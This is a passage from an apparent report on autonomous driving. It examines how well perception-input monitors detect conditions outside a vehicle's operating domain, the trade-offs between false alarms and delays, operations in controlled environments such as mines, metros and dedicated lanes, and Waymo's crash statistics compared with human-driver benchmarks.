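*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) compared many monitors for telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The familiar images came mainly from Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. The researchers set each monitor to accept 95 per cent of familiar images and counted how many unfamiliar ones it also accepted. The table shows the results for the monitor that did best overall.

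| Unfamiliar condition | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Real fog, night and snow | 2 to 8% |
| Real rain | 35% |
| Dense artificial fog | 0% |
| Thin artificial fog | 36% |
| Artificial rain, with drops on the lens | 2% or less |
| Artificial lens flare | 5% |
| Real obstacles lying in the road | 16% |

The monitor detected conditions that change the whole image, such as darkness and dense fog, far better than subtle ones. The artificial images of rain had drops on the lens, while the real ones showed only wet surroundings, and a monitor tuned on the artificial images would have looked almost perfect. A developer whose domain excludes rain should probably rely on a rain sensor.

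Methods that use the perception model's own output did much worse. One common method, which measures how evenly the model spreads its confidence over the possible answers, missed 88 per cent of the images with obstacles and 90 per cent of those with dense artificial fog. Random guessing would miss 95 per cent at this setting.

Some monitors judge single objects rather than whole scenes. *RUNA* (2025) treats the objects in a driving dataset as familiar and reports error rates of 10 and 17 per cent on objects from two general photo collections. These results are encouraging for detecting strange objects in the road, although everyday photographs probably differ from street scenes in ways that make the task easier.

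### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

Monitors score well on these benchmarks by spotting unfamiliar images, whether or not the perception model gets them wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) that this is the wrong target. In their example, a model that labels small photographs was right on 93.7 per cent of the originals, 80.4 per cent at a brightness factor of two, and 37.9 per cent at a factor of four. The figures show no clear point at which an image becomes unfamiliar, and a monitor that rejected every image at a factor of two would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one.

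A model can also fail on familiar images. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that training sets often include images that the trained model gets wrong. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes a related failure, in which an image looks normal and the model answers confidently without detecting the features it usually relies on. The paper proposes checking for those features directly.

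In the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, the model was wrong on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 synthetic test images, by a strict standard for locating the runway. Position checks, image statistics and a monitor of the model's internal values together caught almost half of these errors. They also unnecessarily rejected 31 per cent of all the images, which the researchers consider too many for a safety-critical system.

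The position check rejected 20.5 per cent of the images, and the model was wrong on 22 per cent of those, so rejecting the same number at random would have caught nearly as many errors. The check on image statistics did about as poorly. The monitor of internal values was a much better indicator of error, as the model was wrong on 38 per cent of the images it rejected. The model was still wrong on about 18 per cent of the images that passed all three checks.

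The researchers then degraded the images. In the heaviest artificial fog, the monitor based on image statistics rejected 95 per cent of the images, although the model handled 71 per cent correctly. With a moderate blur like that of frosted glass, the model failed on 39 per cent of the images, but the monitor caught only about one in six of those failures.

A car still has good reason to stop in unfamiliar conditions. If nobody has measured the error rate in fog, the car's operator doesn't know that 71 per cent of the images would turn out fine. Unfamiliarity is also somewhat related to error. Keser and colleagues applied models trained on Cityscapes to street scenes from India. When they kept only the quarter of images most like the training data, one model's score for labelling the parts of the scene rose modestly, from 43.6 to 49.4 out of 100.

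A familiar-looking scene can also lie outside the domain. Dario and colleagues found that about 36 per cent of the 12,212 training images supplied with their dataset fell outside their own domain, and they removed those images. Had they kept them, a comparison with the training data would have treated similar images as normal. The same problem arises if makers train a car in moderate rain but declare it only for dry roads, as recommended in the theory section, because the training data then includes rain. The street just beyond a geofence also looks much like the street just inside. The car needs a rain gauge or a map to detect when it has crossed limits like these.

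### How many alarms are real

Cars rarely leave their domain, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a car leaves its domain in one of every 1,000 miles, and its monitor detects 95 per cent of these exits but gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of ordinary miles. Over 100,000 miles there are 100 exits, of which the monitor detects 95. In the other 99,900 miles it gives 999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9 per cent, are real.

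The false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 1,000 miles for half the alarms to be real. Alternatively, the operator can use other information to judge when an exit is likely. If a storm makes exits a hundred times more common, so that they occur in one mile in ten, 91 per cent of the same monitor's alarms are real.

Monitors that have been tested can be much weaker than the one in this illustration. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026) reports results for a monitor that looks for anomalies in recorded driving data. The monitor caught 23.4 per cent of the anomalies with false alarms on 1 per cent of normal samples, and 52.9 per cent with false alarms on 5 per cent. When it was set to catch 95 per cent, it gave false alarms on 52.8 per cent of normal samples. At that setting, fewer than one alarm in 500 would be real if each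 sample were one of the miles in the illustration. Catching about a quarter of the anomalies is useful to a company collecting unusual drives for its engineers to study, but a car that has to stop safely needs to catch far more.

### What each error costs

If a car fails to detect that it has left its domain, it keeps driving in conditions for which it may have no test evidence. A false alarm may make it stop unnecessarily, which Ünal and colleagues note is itself a hazard in dense traffic. When many cars stop at once, they can also block streets, as happened during the San Francisco power cut described in a later section.

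Suppose the company in the illustration makes its monitor more sensitive, so that it detects 99 per cent of exits instead of 95, but false alarms rise from 1 to 5 per cent of ordinary miles. Over 100,000 miles, the car drives four fewer miles outside its domain and makes about 4,000 more unnecessary stops. If it would crash once in 10,000 miles outside the domain, the change prevents 0.0004 crashes. The change is worth making only if fewer than one in 10 million unnecessary stops causes a crash of similar severity, and a rate that low seems unlikely on a busy road.

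The answer can be different for floodwater. If the car would crash once in every ten miles it drove outside its domain, the same change would prevent 0.4 crashes, and would reduce crashes overall as long as fewer than one stop in 10,000 caused one. The alarm for standing water should therefore be far more sensitive than the alarm for drizzle, so a single threshold for "unfamiliar" can't work for both. A milder response to a doubtful alarm, such as slowing down, also makes false alarms less harmful.

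Benchmarks often rank monitors by a score averaged over every possible alarm threshold, which hides the effect of choosing a particular one. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a comparison of monitors for agents that learn by trial and error, found that the ranking could change with the measure. For one kind of anomaly, the monitor with fewer false alarms at a fixed detection rate had the worse average score. The paper concludes that anyone choosing a monitor must decide whether the average score, false alarms or detection speed matters most.

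### Noticing in time

Detecting a departure from the domain quickly makes false alarms harder to avoid, because the easiest way to confirm an alarm is to wait for more images. A monitor that rejects 5 per cent of familiar images would reject one every two seconds from a camera that takes ten images a second. If the car responded only after three rejections in a row, and the errors were independent, false alarms would fall to about one every 13 minutes. But successive images are very similar, so waiting prevents fewer false alarms than this calculation suggests.

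*Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats the problem as detecting when the errors in the car's predictions of where other road users will go change. The car can measure these errors a few moments after each prediction. The paper judges a monitor by its worst-case average delay in detecting a change and by the mean time between false alarms. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) uses the same two measures, and rates some driving datasets as harder because periods of low and high prediction error are difficult to tell apart even in normal driving.

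For the best detectors of this kind, the delay grows roughly with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, provided the readings are independent. If a monitor takes ten readings a second, reducing false alarms from one an hour to one every 1,000 hours would lengthen a two-second delay to about 3.3 seconds. The longer delay is worth accepting in light traffic, but at 100 km/h the car travels another 36 metres in the extra time.

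A car can be briefly unsafe even if it promptly detects that it has left its domain. Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* gives the example of a car following another on a motorway when rain begins. A gap that was safe on the dry road may be too short on the wet one. If the cars are travelling at 100 km/h and the safe gap grows from 30 to 46 metres, a car that was 35 metres behind is suddenly 11 metres too close. If it then drives 2 metres per second slower than the car ahead, it needs five or six seconds to restore the gap. Fraunhofer proposes that the car carry on only if it can restore a safe gap soon enough and can still brake hard enough to avoid a collision in the meantime. Otherwise it should begin a minimal risk manoeuvre.

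A car sometimes detects the edge of its domain too late to stop gently. Suppose a car comes over a crest at 80 km/h and its sensors first detect water in the dip 60 metres ahead. With one second to react and gentle braking at 2 m/s², it needs 146 metres to stop. Emergency braking at 8 m/s² would stop it in 53 metres, but with some risk of being hit from behind. If the monitor took one more second to confirm that the water was not just a wet patch, even emergency braking would need 75 metres, and the car would enter the flood. A later section covers a recall prompted by flooded roads.

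A lorry can hide a closed lane in the same way until the lorry moves over. Better image recognition would help little in either case, because the obstacle comes into the camera's view too late. The car would need advance warning, such as the highway authority's notice of the closure or a report from another car that had already reached the water.

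## Places where the road is built or changed for the machine

Some operators supply that kind of warning, or make it unnecessary, by controlling the place where their vehicles run. A metro company keeps everyone off the track and a mining company decides who may drive near its trucks, but a highway authority may be able to do little more than add posts and sensors to a lane that the public still uses. Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Systems on a Leash* gives the general rule that the more tightly the environment is limited, the more of the work a machine can do alone. Its example of a closed environment is the driverless underground train, and its example of an open one is automated driving on public roads with a human monitoring it. Waymo's driverless taxis are now a large exception on public roads.

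### Driverless trains and container terminals

Driverless metros have the most restricted surroundings. The track runs in a tunnel, on a viaduct or behind a fence, and on many lines platform doors keep passengers away from it until a train has stopped. A signalling system keeps the trains apart, so they can run without recognising anything by camera. The metro in Lille has worked this way since 1983, long before carmakers used learned perception models. The metros' success is therefore good evidence for fences and signalling, but little evidence of how learned software behaves in a narrow domain.

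The remaining failures tend to come from the equipment. In June 2019 a driverless train on Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line set off from a terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. A broken wire had kept the command to change direction from reaching the motors. Nothing in the train's surroundings was unusual, so tighter limits on the domain would not have prevented the crash.

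Container ports apply the same idea to vehicles with tyres. A terminal in Rotterdam has used driverless vehicles since the 1990s to carry containers between the quay and the stacks, and people stay out of the yard while the vehicles are running.

### Haul trucks in mines

In open-pit mines, driverless trucks carry ore and waste rock along roads that the mining company builds, maps and repairs. The company also trains the people who drive other vehicles there and can give them a display that shows the trucks' planned paths.

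According to Caterpillar's *Building on a 40-Year Legacy of Development Expertise*, the company's more than 820 driverless trucks have hauled over 11 billion tonnes with no reported injuries. At the Roy Hill mine in Australia, 78 converted trucks have moved more than 500 million tonnes, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026). These are companies' own figures, and tonnes are a poor denominator for safety because they don't measure how long the trucks drove or how often they met another vehicle.

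*From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) examined 998 safety incidents at one mine in Western Australia that ran both driverless and manned trucks. From the 2014 to the 2018 financial year, the driverless trucks averaged 866 incidents per million hours, about 11 per cent fewer than the manned trucks' 968. The difference could be due to chance, because if the underlying rates were equal and the incidents were split evenly between the two kinds of truck, a gap at least this large would appear about 8 per cent of the time. An uneven split would make such a gap more likely.

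The causes differed more clearly than the rates. The most common hazard for manned trucks was the driver's awareness, while for driverless trucks it was the condition of the haul road, including objects lying on it. This was the case even though the roads were private and had no public traffic. Pascoe and colleagues conclude that automation changed the mine's risks but did not eliminate them.

*Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024), a University of Queensland paper, is more favourable. It describes the overall collision risk as "markedly lower" than with manual trucks, using incident records from BHP's Jimblebar mine as an example. Both findings can be true if collisions are only a small share of all incidents.

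Jimblebar has also had collisions. In March 2019 one driverless truck slid into another on a road slick with rain. One was loaded and travelling at 27 km/h, and the other was empty and travelling at 14 km/h. No workers were nearby. Mining Technology reports that BHP had not limited the trucks' speed for the unexpected rain, and that the state regulator issued the mine an improvement notice. The regulator's code of practice at the time gave only a general instruction about suspending work in "adverse weather". Mining Magazine's *Autonomous trucks collide at Jimblebar* attributes the crash to road conditions, not to a fault in the control system. But a written domain should give the control system a rule that lowers the speed limit in rain, like the one for the imaginary shuttle.

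In another accident, a sign that people needed was missing. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a night shift on which a controller sent a driverless truck to turn right at a junction and loop round to an excavator. The junction was on the control system's map, which the truck followed correctly, but nobody had marked the junction on the ground or put up a sign. The driver of an oncoming water cart had equipment for monitoring the truck's path but was not fully aware of where it would go. The truck was travelling at about 40 km/h and detected the cart too late to prevent a collision, which left the cart's driver with minor injuries.

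A truck can also be dangerous after it has stopped. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes two driverless trucks that stopped when a communications trailer failed, as they should when they lose contact. Two operators went to recover them manually, but the trucks drove forward as the operators tried to board. A minimal risk condition therefore needs a safe procedure for ending it, and mines can at least train the people who carry it out.

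The regulator also expects competent control-room operators and checks on local conditions, according to Fully Loaded. BHP says that driverless trucks cut its operating costs by 20 per cent. A mine owner that pays for better roads and a control room receives the savings, while a city that repaints its streets for a taxi company rarely does.

### A car park with its own sensors

At Stuttgart airport, Bosch and Mercedes-Benz put sensors into the car park. These include cameras that detect lanes and obstacles, according to Bosch's *Stuttgart airport set to welcome fully automated and driverless parking*. A customer leaves the car and gives a command by smartphone, and the empty car drives itself to a parking space and later comes back.

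Images from fixed cameras are easier to interpret than images from a moving car. Each fixed camera views the same ramps and pillars every day under similar lighting, so most changes in the picture come from cars, people and objects left behind. This removes from the input space most of the variation in background and viewpoint that a model on a car would have to learn. Engineers can also check for blind spots before the system opens.

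The resulting domain is very small. Reuters' *Bosch, Mercedes-Benz to roll out fully-automated parking at Stuttgart Airport* (2022) reports that the authorities had approved the system for a single car park, and that customers needed an S-Class or EQS built from July 2022 onwards. According to Bosch's *World first*, only certain versions of those cars qualified. Each new building needs sensors before it can offer the service, and the sensors bring in no revenue until customers have compatible cars. If one visiting car in 200 were compatible, a garage with 2,000 visits a day could provide the service for ten of those visits.

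The approval followed several years of trials, including one at the Mercedes-Benz Museum, where the partners received permission in 2019 to run selected cars without a safety driver. The approval does not establish an accident rate, so comparing the garage with a mine would require the number of parking trips and collisions. It is also unclear whether the Stuttgart service still takes customers in 2026.

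### A shuttle on its own track

The ParkShuttle, which opened to the public in 1999, links a metro station with the Rivium business park near Rotterdam. It carries passengers without a driver or steward on board. *Rivium 1.0*, by the system's supplier, 2getthere, says that rail was too expensive for a 1.2 km link and that 2getthere won the work because of its experience with automated vehicles in the port. The builders put the track where planners had intended a bike path, so the strip would still be useful if the shuttles disappointed.

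The vehicles have this track to themselves except at crossings, where barriers hold back other traffic. The route has since grown, and 2getthere's *Rivium* gives its length as 3.6 km. It reports six 22-person vehicles, more than 700,000 trips, over 5.4 million passengers and 99 per cent availability over 15 years. Availability measures how often the service could run, not how safely it ran.

If every trip covered the full 3.6 km, the number of trips puts the shuttles' total distance at roughly 2.5 million km (1.6 million miles). By the RAND figures in the theory section, driving that far without any crashes would be just enough to show that their rate of reported crashes is no higher than the human rate. That benchmark is too generous, because it comes from all American roads and not from slow traffic on a separate track.

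Moving the shuttles off their dedicated track has proved difficult. In early 2017, ITS International's *Dutch autonomous vehicle to operate without driver* announced that they would run on public roads without a driver or supervisor from 2018. 2getthere's *RIVIUM 3.0* later gave 2021 as the date for extending the route through mixed traffic to a stop for the city's water buses. When a new fleet entered service in December 2022, Pitane Blue described it as running between the same metro station and business park, at first alongside the shuttle bus then serving the route. The supplier still describes the system as running on dedicated guideways with crossings.

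The region had already had driverless shuttles on a track for 26 years when a separate self-driving bus was due to start carrying passengers on public roads to Rotterdam The Hague Airport in August 2025. De Ruiter (2025) reports that the bus would have a driver on board because Dutch law did not yet allow it to run without one. Part of the obstacle is legal, so the delay does not show how much harder the open road is for the technology.

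### A priority lane on a Japanese motorway

Japan has tried a weaker kind of separation on the Shin-Tomei Expressway, which runs between Tokyo and Nagoya. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the transport ministry would make one of the three lanes in each direction a priority lane for self-driving trucks for about 100 km, from 10 pm to 5 am on weekdays. Ordinary vehicles could still use the lane. The trial was to begin on 3 March 2025 and last about a year.

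Choosing those hours probably reduces traffic more than the lane's status does. The weather is the same as in the other lanes, and cars can still cut in. According to EVMagz, the trial also uses roadside sensors that detect vehicles and send traffic information to the trucks. A truck can use this information to make room for a car on a slip road before its own cameras can see the car clearly.

The eventual aim is Level 4, but trucks on this road still had drivers in early 2026. Logistics Manager describes a test in which a lorry made two round trips on a route of about 500 km, using the automation for around 100 km of the Shin-Tomei each way. EVMagz describes the system as Level 2. The four journeys covered about 400 automated kilometres in total. Even with no failures, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about one per 130 km. The test was useful for other purposes,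 such as studying trailer sway and whether the truck kept to its schedule.

### A connected lane in Michigan

Interstate 94 between Ann Arbor and Detroit is even closer to an ordinary road. The Michigan Department of Transportation's *I-94 Connected and Automated Vehicle Corridor Project* describes roads as complex and unpredictable for both human drivers and automated systems, and proposes an express lane that would "simplify operations for vehicles". The lane would replace an existing one in each direction for about 39 miles. It would have better paving, new lane lines, signs, and poles with cameras, radar and radio equipment. Flexible posts would probably separate it from the other lanes.

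Drivers could enter and leave through openings at least 2,000 feet long, roughly one between each pair of ramps. At 70 mph, a car would pass a 2,000-foot opening in about 20 seconds. Between openings, the posts should prevent most vehicles from cutting in, so a car would face merging traffic only in places that can be marked on its map in advance. It would still have to handle weather, debris and sudden braking ahead.

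All vehicles except large lorries, which have to keep to the right, could use the lane at first. The department might later reserve it for connected and automated cars if enough of them appear. Michigan Public (2024) reports that, for now, the lane is meant to interact with Level 2 driver assistance.

Cavnue, a private company that develops such roads, built a three-mile pilot lane that opened in spring 2024. The Michigan Department of Transportation expected the pilot to end in December 2025, while Roads & Bridges' *Michigan DOT Initiates Smart Highway Pilot Testing* (2024) gave its length as three to five years. It is unclear whether the lane is still operating. Cavnue (2025) announced that the full corridor received federal environmental approval in May 2025, but the state still says it is evaluating the project.

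The pilot was too short to provide much evidence about crashes. If 20,000 vehicles a day used the three-mile lane, they would cover about 22 million miles a year, and by RAND's figures it would take three years to show a 20 per cent reduction in reported crashes. Irwin, a politician whom Cavnue approached early on, told Current Magazine that he saw great promise in automated cars, but "it wasn't clear in their pitch what they were trying to test".

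Cavnue has paid for the design work and the pilot, and the state expects private money to build the rest. Drivers may end up repaying some of it, because a 2021 Michigan law allows a charge for using such lanes, although a toll on an interstate would also need federal approval. In May 2025 the commissioners of Washtenaw County, which includes Ann Arbor, voted unanimously against the corridor and toll lanes. Transport Topics' *Michigan County Board Opposes I-94 Self-Driving Corridor* quotes their concern that tolls would burden people with low incomes the most. The state answered that it had consulted the public extensively and had no record of the county opposing the project at the time.

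Other American corridors are also at the testing stage. Ohio and Indiana are spending $8.8 million on a truck project on Interstate 70, mostly to test the vehicles. Land Line's *More automated trucks hit I-70* (2026) reports that professional drivers are in the seats. Tennessee has chosen Cavnue for a pilot on Interstate 40 that should run through 2028, according to Truck News' *Tennessee moves forward with Smart Freight pilot program*.

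### Small changes to many roads

China is trying roadside equipment on a larger scale. In 2024 its government selected 20 cities and groups of cities for pilots of "vehicle-road-cloud integration", which were to run until 2026. Cameras and radar beside the road send what they detect to a cloud service and to cars equipped to receive it. A car might then be warned of a cyclist behind a bus before its own sensors could detect the cyclist.

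Such equipment gives the car another source of information, but it does not narrow the input space as a fence does, because the cyclist is still there. The warnings can also be late, wrong or missing, and the developer has to show what the car does in each case. If the car depends on the warnings, a failed roadside unit takes it outside its ODD, much as the failed communications trailer stopped the mining trucks. If the car can drive safely without them, the equipment provides an extra margin. That design is easier to defend, but the expense is harder to justify to whoever pays for the equipment.

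Road standards offer a cheaper approach. The Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD) is the national standard for signs, signals and markings in the United States. Its 11th edition, published in December 2023, added a Part 5 on automated vehicles. Part 5 is mostly guidance, which road agencies should normally follow but may depart from for good reason. It recommends lane lines at least 6 inches wide on freeways and dotted lines across the openings at entrance and exit ramps.

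The Minnesota road tests support the second recommendation much better than the first, though a state that is repainting a road anyway can adopt both at modest cost. A developer who relies on the MUTCD's markings needs every agency whose roads the cars use to keep paying for the markings' maintenance.

### Why the comparison says little about inputs alone

These vehicles seem to need a driver less when the operator controls more of the environment. Several other things change along with the range of inputs, so the narrower range may not fully explain this.

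| Place | Other road users | Driver on board | Help from outside the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless metro | Normally none on the track | No | Central signalling |
| Mine | Trained workers | No | Control room, and displays in manned vehicles |
| Stuttgart car park | Customers and their cars | No | Sensors in the building |
| ParkShuttle | Public at crossings only | No | Barriers and fleet control |
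| Shin-Tomei priority lane | Ordinary traffic at night | Yes | Roadside traffic sensors |
| I-94 lane | Ordinary traffic | Yes | Roadside sensors and posts |

Speed could explain much of the pattern. Crash energy rises with the square of speed, so a vehicle at 30 km/h carries a sixteenth of the energy it would at 120 km/h. A slow shuttle with a mediocre perception model might therefore injure fewer people than a fast lorry with an excellent one. Training also matters, because miners who know where the trucks turn will avoid situations that an untrained visitor would walk into. Where the public is absent, a mistake that would kill a pedestrian on a street may only damage another truck, as at Jimblebar.

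The records are hard to compare because mines count incidents per hour, Caterpillar counts tonnes, and 2getthere counts passengers. A scheme that ended after a bad year is also less likely to have a web page about its safety record.

Pascoe and colleagues' study avoids some of these problems by comparing two kinds of truck in one mine, but it changes the driver and keeps the surroundings the same. To measure the value of the surroundings, researchers would have to run the same machine in two places that differ only in what it encounters. The ParkShuttle's extension into mixed traffic could have come close to this comparison if the vehicles had kept the same speed.

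A test on I-94 could isolate the effect of the lane with posts far better than a comparison between a mine and a motorway. Researchers could drive the same cars in that lane and the one beside it, on the same days, and count how often the driver assistance switched itself off. If it switched off ten times per 1,000 miles in the ordinary lane and five times in the lane with posts, about 5,000 miles in each would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Ten cars making 20 passes a day could cover that distance in a three-mile lane in a little over a week. The test would not show whether the lane reduces crashes.

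### Who should adapt

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, argued with Yuanqing Lin in a 2016 *Wired* article that self-driving cars would need modest changes to roads and a public that understood how the cars behave. In 2018 Ng suggested asking people to be lawful and considerate around the cars, instead of building software to cope with someone on a pogo stick. Tadayoshi Mannami, a manager in Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' mobility business, goes further. In the company's *Autonomous trucking shifts into gear in Japan*, he says that truly autonomous driving requires all traffic to become autonomous, coordinated by control infrastructure, which his company sells. Waymo's cars share the road with human drivers, which is evidence against the claim that all traffic must be autonomous.

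Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, objected to Ng's suggestion. He pointed out that the promise that self-driving cars would prevent deaths now seemed to depend on everyone else changing their behaviour. A precedent is the campaign against "jaywalking" by American motoring groups in the 1920s. It helped turn shared streets into places for cars, as the historian Peter Norton has described, and much of the burden fell on pedestrians who had not bought cars.

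Opponents of the I-94 project make a similar complaint about money and space. Yousef Rabhi, a Washtenaw County commissioner, told WEMU (2024) that a private company would profit from infrastructure the public owns. He later told WEMU (2025) that people did not want to give up a lane for technology the average person cannot afford. The state replies that everyone may use the lane at first and that all drivers will benefit when its sensors detect a breakdown quickly. That answer is reasonable while the lane stays open to everyone and free, but the plan allows for restricting access and charging drivers later.

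Developers of camera-led or map-free systems, such as Tesla and the British company Wayve, object to adapting roads for a different reason. They want cars that can drive on existing roads without special equipment or a detailed map of each street. The United States alone has around four million miles of public road, so a car that needs posts and radio poles would have a tiny domain for many years. A car that doesn't need them also has less trouble when a pole fails. But cameras misread current roads in ways that better paint could prevent, as at the Minnesota exit ramps without dotted lines.

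Much of the disagreement concerns changes that help only the machine. A missing stop sign or a confusing ramp endangers human drivers too, so a road agency can justify fixing it even if automated cars never arrive. A radio beacon helps only the vehicles equipped to receive it, and a rule that keeps pedestrians behind a gate restricts people who gain nothing from it. An agency with a small budget would therefore do better to start by fixing signs and markings that cause errors by both human drivers and camera systems, and leave beacons to companies that, like mine owners, can recover the cost.

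## Crash statistics from driverless fleets

Waymo's taxis drive on streets that nobody has adapted for them, and the company publishes enough data for outsiders to compare the taxis' crash rate with that of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The crash counts come from reports that companies must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, under a 2021 rule called the Standing General Order.

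### What Waymo reports

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |

Waymo reports the reductions and the number of crashes avoided, and the counts are calculated from those. The intervals are simple Poisson calculations that account for chance in Waymo's crash count but not for errors in the human benchmark.

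The September 2026 claim in the headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) comes from the bottom row. The 95 per cent figure is based on three crashes. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. One more confirmed serious crash would lower the figure to 93 per cent.

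Waymo reports that its reduction in serious crashes compared with human drivers rose from 92 per cent at about 170 million miles to 94 per cent in March 2026 and 95 per cent in June. The March and June figures both imply a total of three serious crashes, so the fleet seems to have had none in the 50.7 million miles between them, when human drivers would have had about eight. But even at Waymo's earlier rate, the fleet would drive that far without a serious crash about half the time, so the rise from 94 to 95 per cent is not evidence that the cars improved.

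Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers the mileage too small for a statistical test.

The reductions differ greatly by type of crash. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while Waymo had 15. Waymo had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians instead of 93, and 9 with cyclists instead of 65. Rear-end injury crashes fell less, from 169 to 88. They make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the human ones.

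### Choosing the human benchmark

A fleet that drives only on chosen streets in mild weather has to be compared with people driving on the same streets, in the same weather and at the same hours. Suppose human drivers in a city crash 6 times per million miles downtown and twice per million miles in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Suppose also that a driverless fleet crashes 2.4 times per million miles, does 70 per cent of its driving downtown and does not drive in rain. Humans drive a tenth of their miles in rain, which doubles their crash rate. The fleet does half its driving at night, compared with a fifth for humans, whose crash rate is 50 per cent higher at night.

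| Human drivers used for comparison | Crashes per million miles | The fleet's result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole city | 2.8 | 14% fewer |
| Same mix of streets | 4.8 | 50% fewer |
| Same streets, dry weather only | 4.4 | 45% fewer |
| Same streets, dry weather, same hours | 5.0 | 52% fewer |

If the fleet instead did 95 per cent of its driving in the suburbs, the benchmark for the same streets would be 2.2. The fleet's crash rate would then be 9 per cent higher than that of human drivers, even though it is below the city average.

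Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) set out the method behind the company's figures in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. They used the company's own mileage, 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. They based the human benchmark on police crash records and state estimates of distance driven, limited to the same places and the same types of vehicle and road. Waymo's vehicles had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections than the benchmark, with an interval of 87 to 99 per cent. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo's vehicles than for human drivers.

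To adjust for place, Waymo divides each area into map cells. If *wᵢ* is the share of Waymo's miles in cell *i* and *rᵢ* is the human crash rate there, the benchmark is:

*B* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *wₙrₙ*

This is the step from the first row of the example to the second. Waymo does not adjust for the hour, as in the last row, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages that can't be split by hour. Waymo's researchers have found that crash rates are generally higher late at night, so leaving out the hour makes the fleet look worse than it should if it does more of its driving at those times than human drivers do.

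The method also does not adjust for particular storms. If Waymo takes its cars off the road during a storm while people keep driving, the human crash rate includes crashes in conditions that the fleet avoided. The effect is probably small in these cities. If 1 per cent of human miles were driven in severe weather, at five times the normal crash rate, the human average would be 4 per cent higher than without those miles.

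Unreported crashes have a larger effect. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32 per cent of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury figure by 47 per cent to allow for them. Without this correction, the 82 per cent reduction would be 74 per cent. The airbag and serious-injury benchmarks have no such correction, which probably makes those comparisons slightly less favourable to Waymo.

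Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. US police recorded about 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with the first figure makes the fleet look almost twice as bad. Waymo uses crashed vehicles for both its fleet and the human benchmark. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, as police data would, so if a driver swerves around a stopped Waymo and hits a third car, the crash doesn't count against the fleet.

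### Independent checks

The most thorough outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the descriptions in federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. Only 22 per cent of 736 incidents met that standard. Some of the rest were trivial contacts that a human driver would never have reported.

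Waymo's driverless cars had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million miles. Their rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers, with an uncertainty interval of 60 to 75 per cent. Injury crashes were 81 per cent fewer. The study is a preprint, the judgements about which crashes were reportable are subjective, and the mileage figures come from Waymo. But the researchers coded the crashes themselves, and they didn't correct for crashes that human drivers don't report, which would have raised the human rate.

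The study also separates cars that hit the vehicle in front from cars that were hit from behind. Compared with the human rate, Waymo's rate was 91 per cent lower for hitting the vehicle in front and 40 per cent lower for being hit from behind, though the second difference could be due to chance. A driving system has more control over its own braking than over the driver behind, which helps to explain why the reduction was smaller for cars hit from behind. The results for cyclists are inconclusive. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, slightly more than the human rate would predict, but the interval runs from 62 per cent fewer to 3.7 times as many.

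The two benchmarks for human drivers differ widely in San Francisco. The IIHS figure, from Teoh and colleagues, is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's is 6.71. In Phoenix the figures are 1.33 and 1.95, and correcting for unreported crashes accounts for that gap almost exactly. The same correction raises the San Francisco figure of 1.27 only to about 1.9. Much of the remaining difference is probably geographic, because the IIHS figure covers the whole urbanised area, while Waymo's gives most weight to the streets where its cars drive most.

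This disagreement matters because San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 1,024 injury crashes that Waymo expects from human drivers. Using the IIHS rate there instead of Waymo's, with the correction for unreported crashes, would lower the overall reduction from 82 to about 71 per cent. Removing that correction everywhere as well would lower it to 57 per cent. Both figures are pessimistic, because weighting by place is better in principle, and both are still large reductions.

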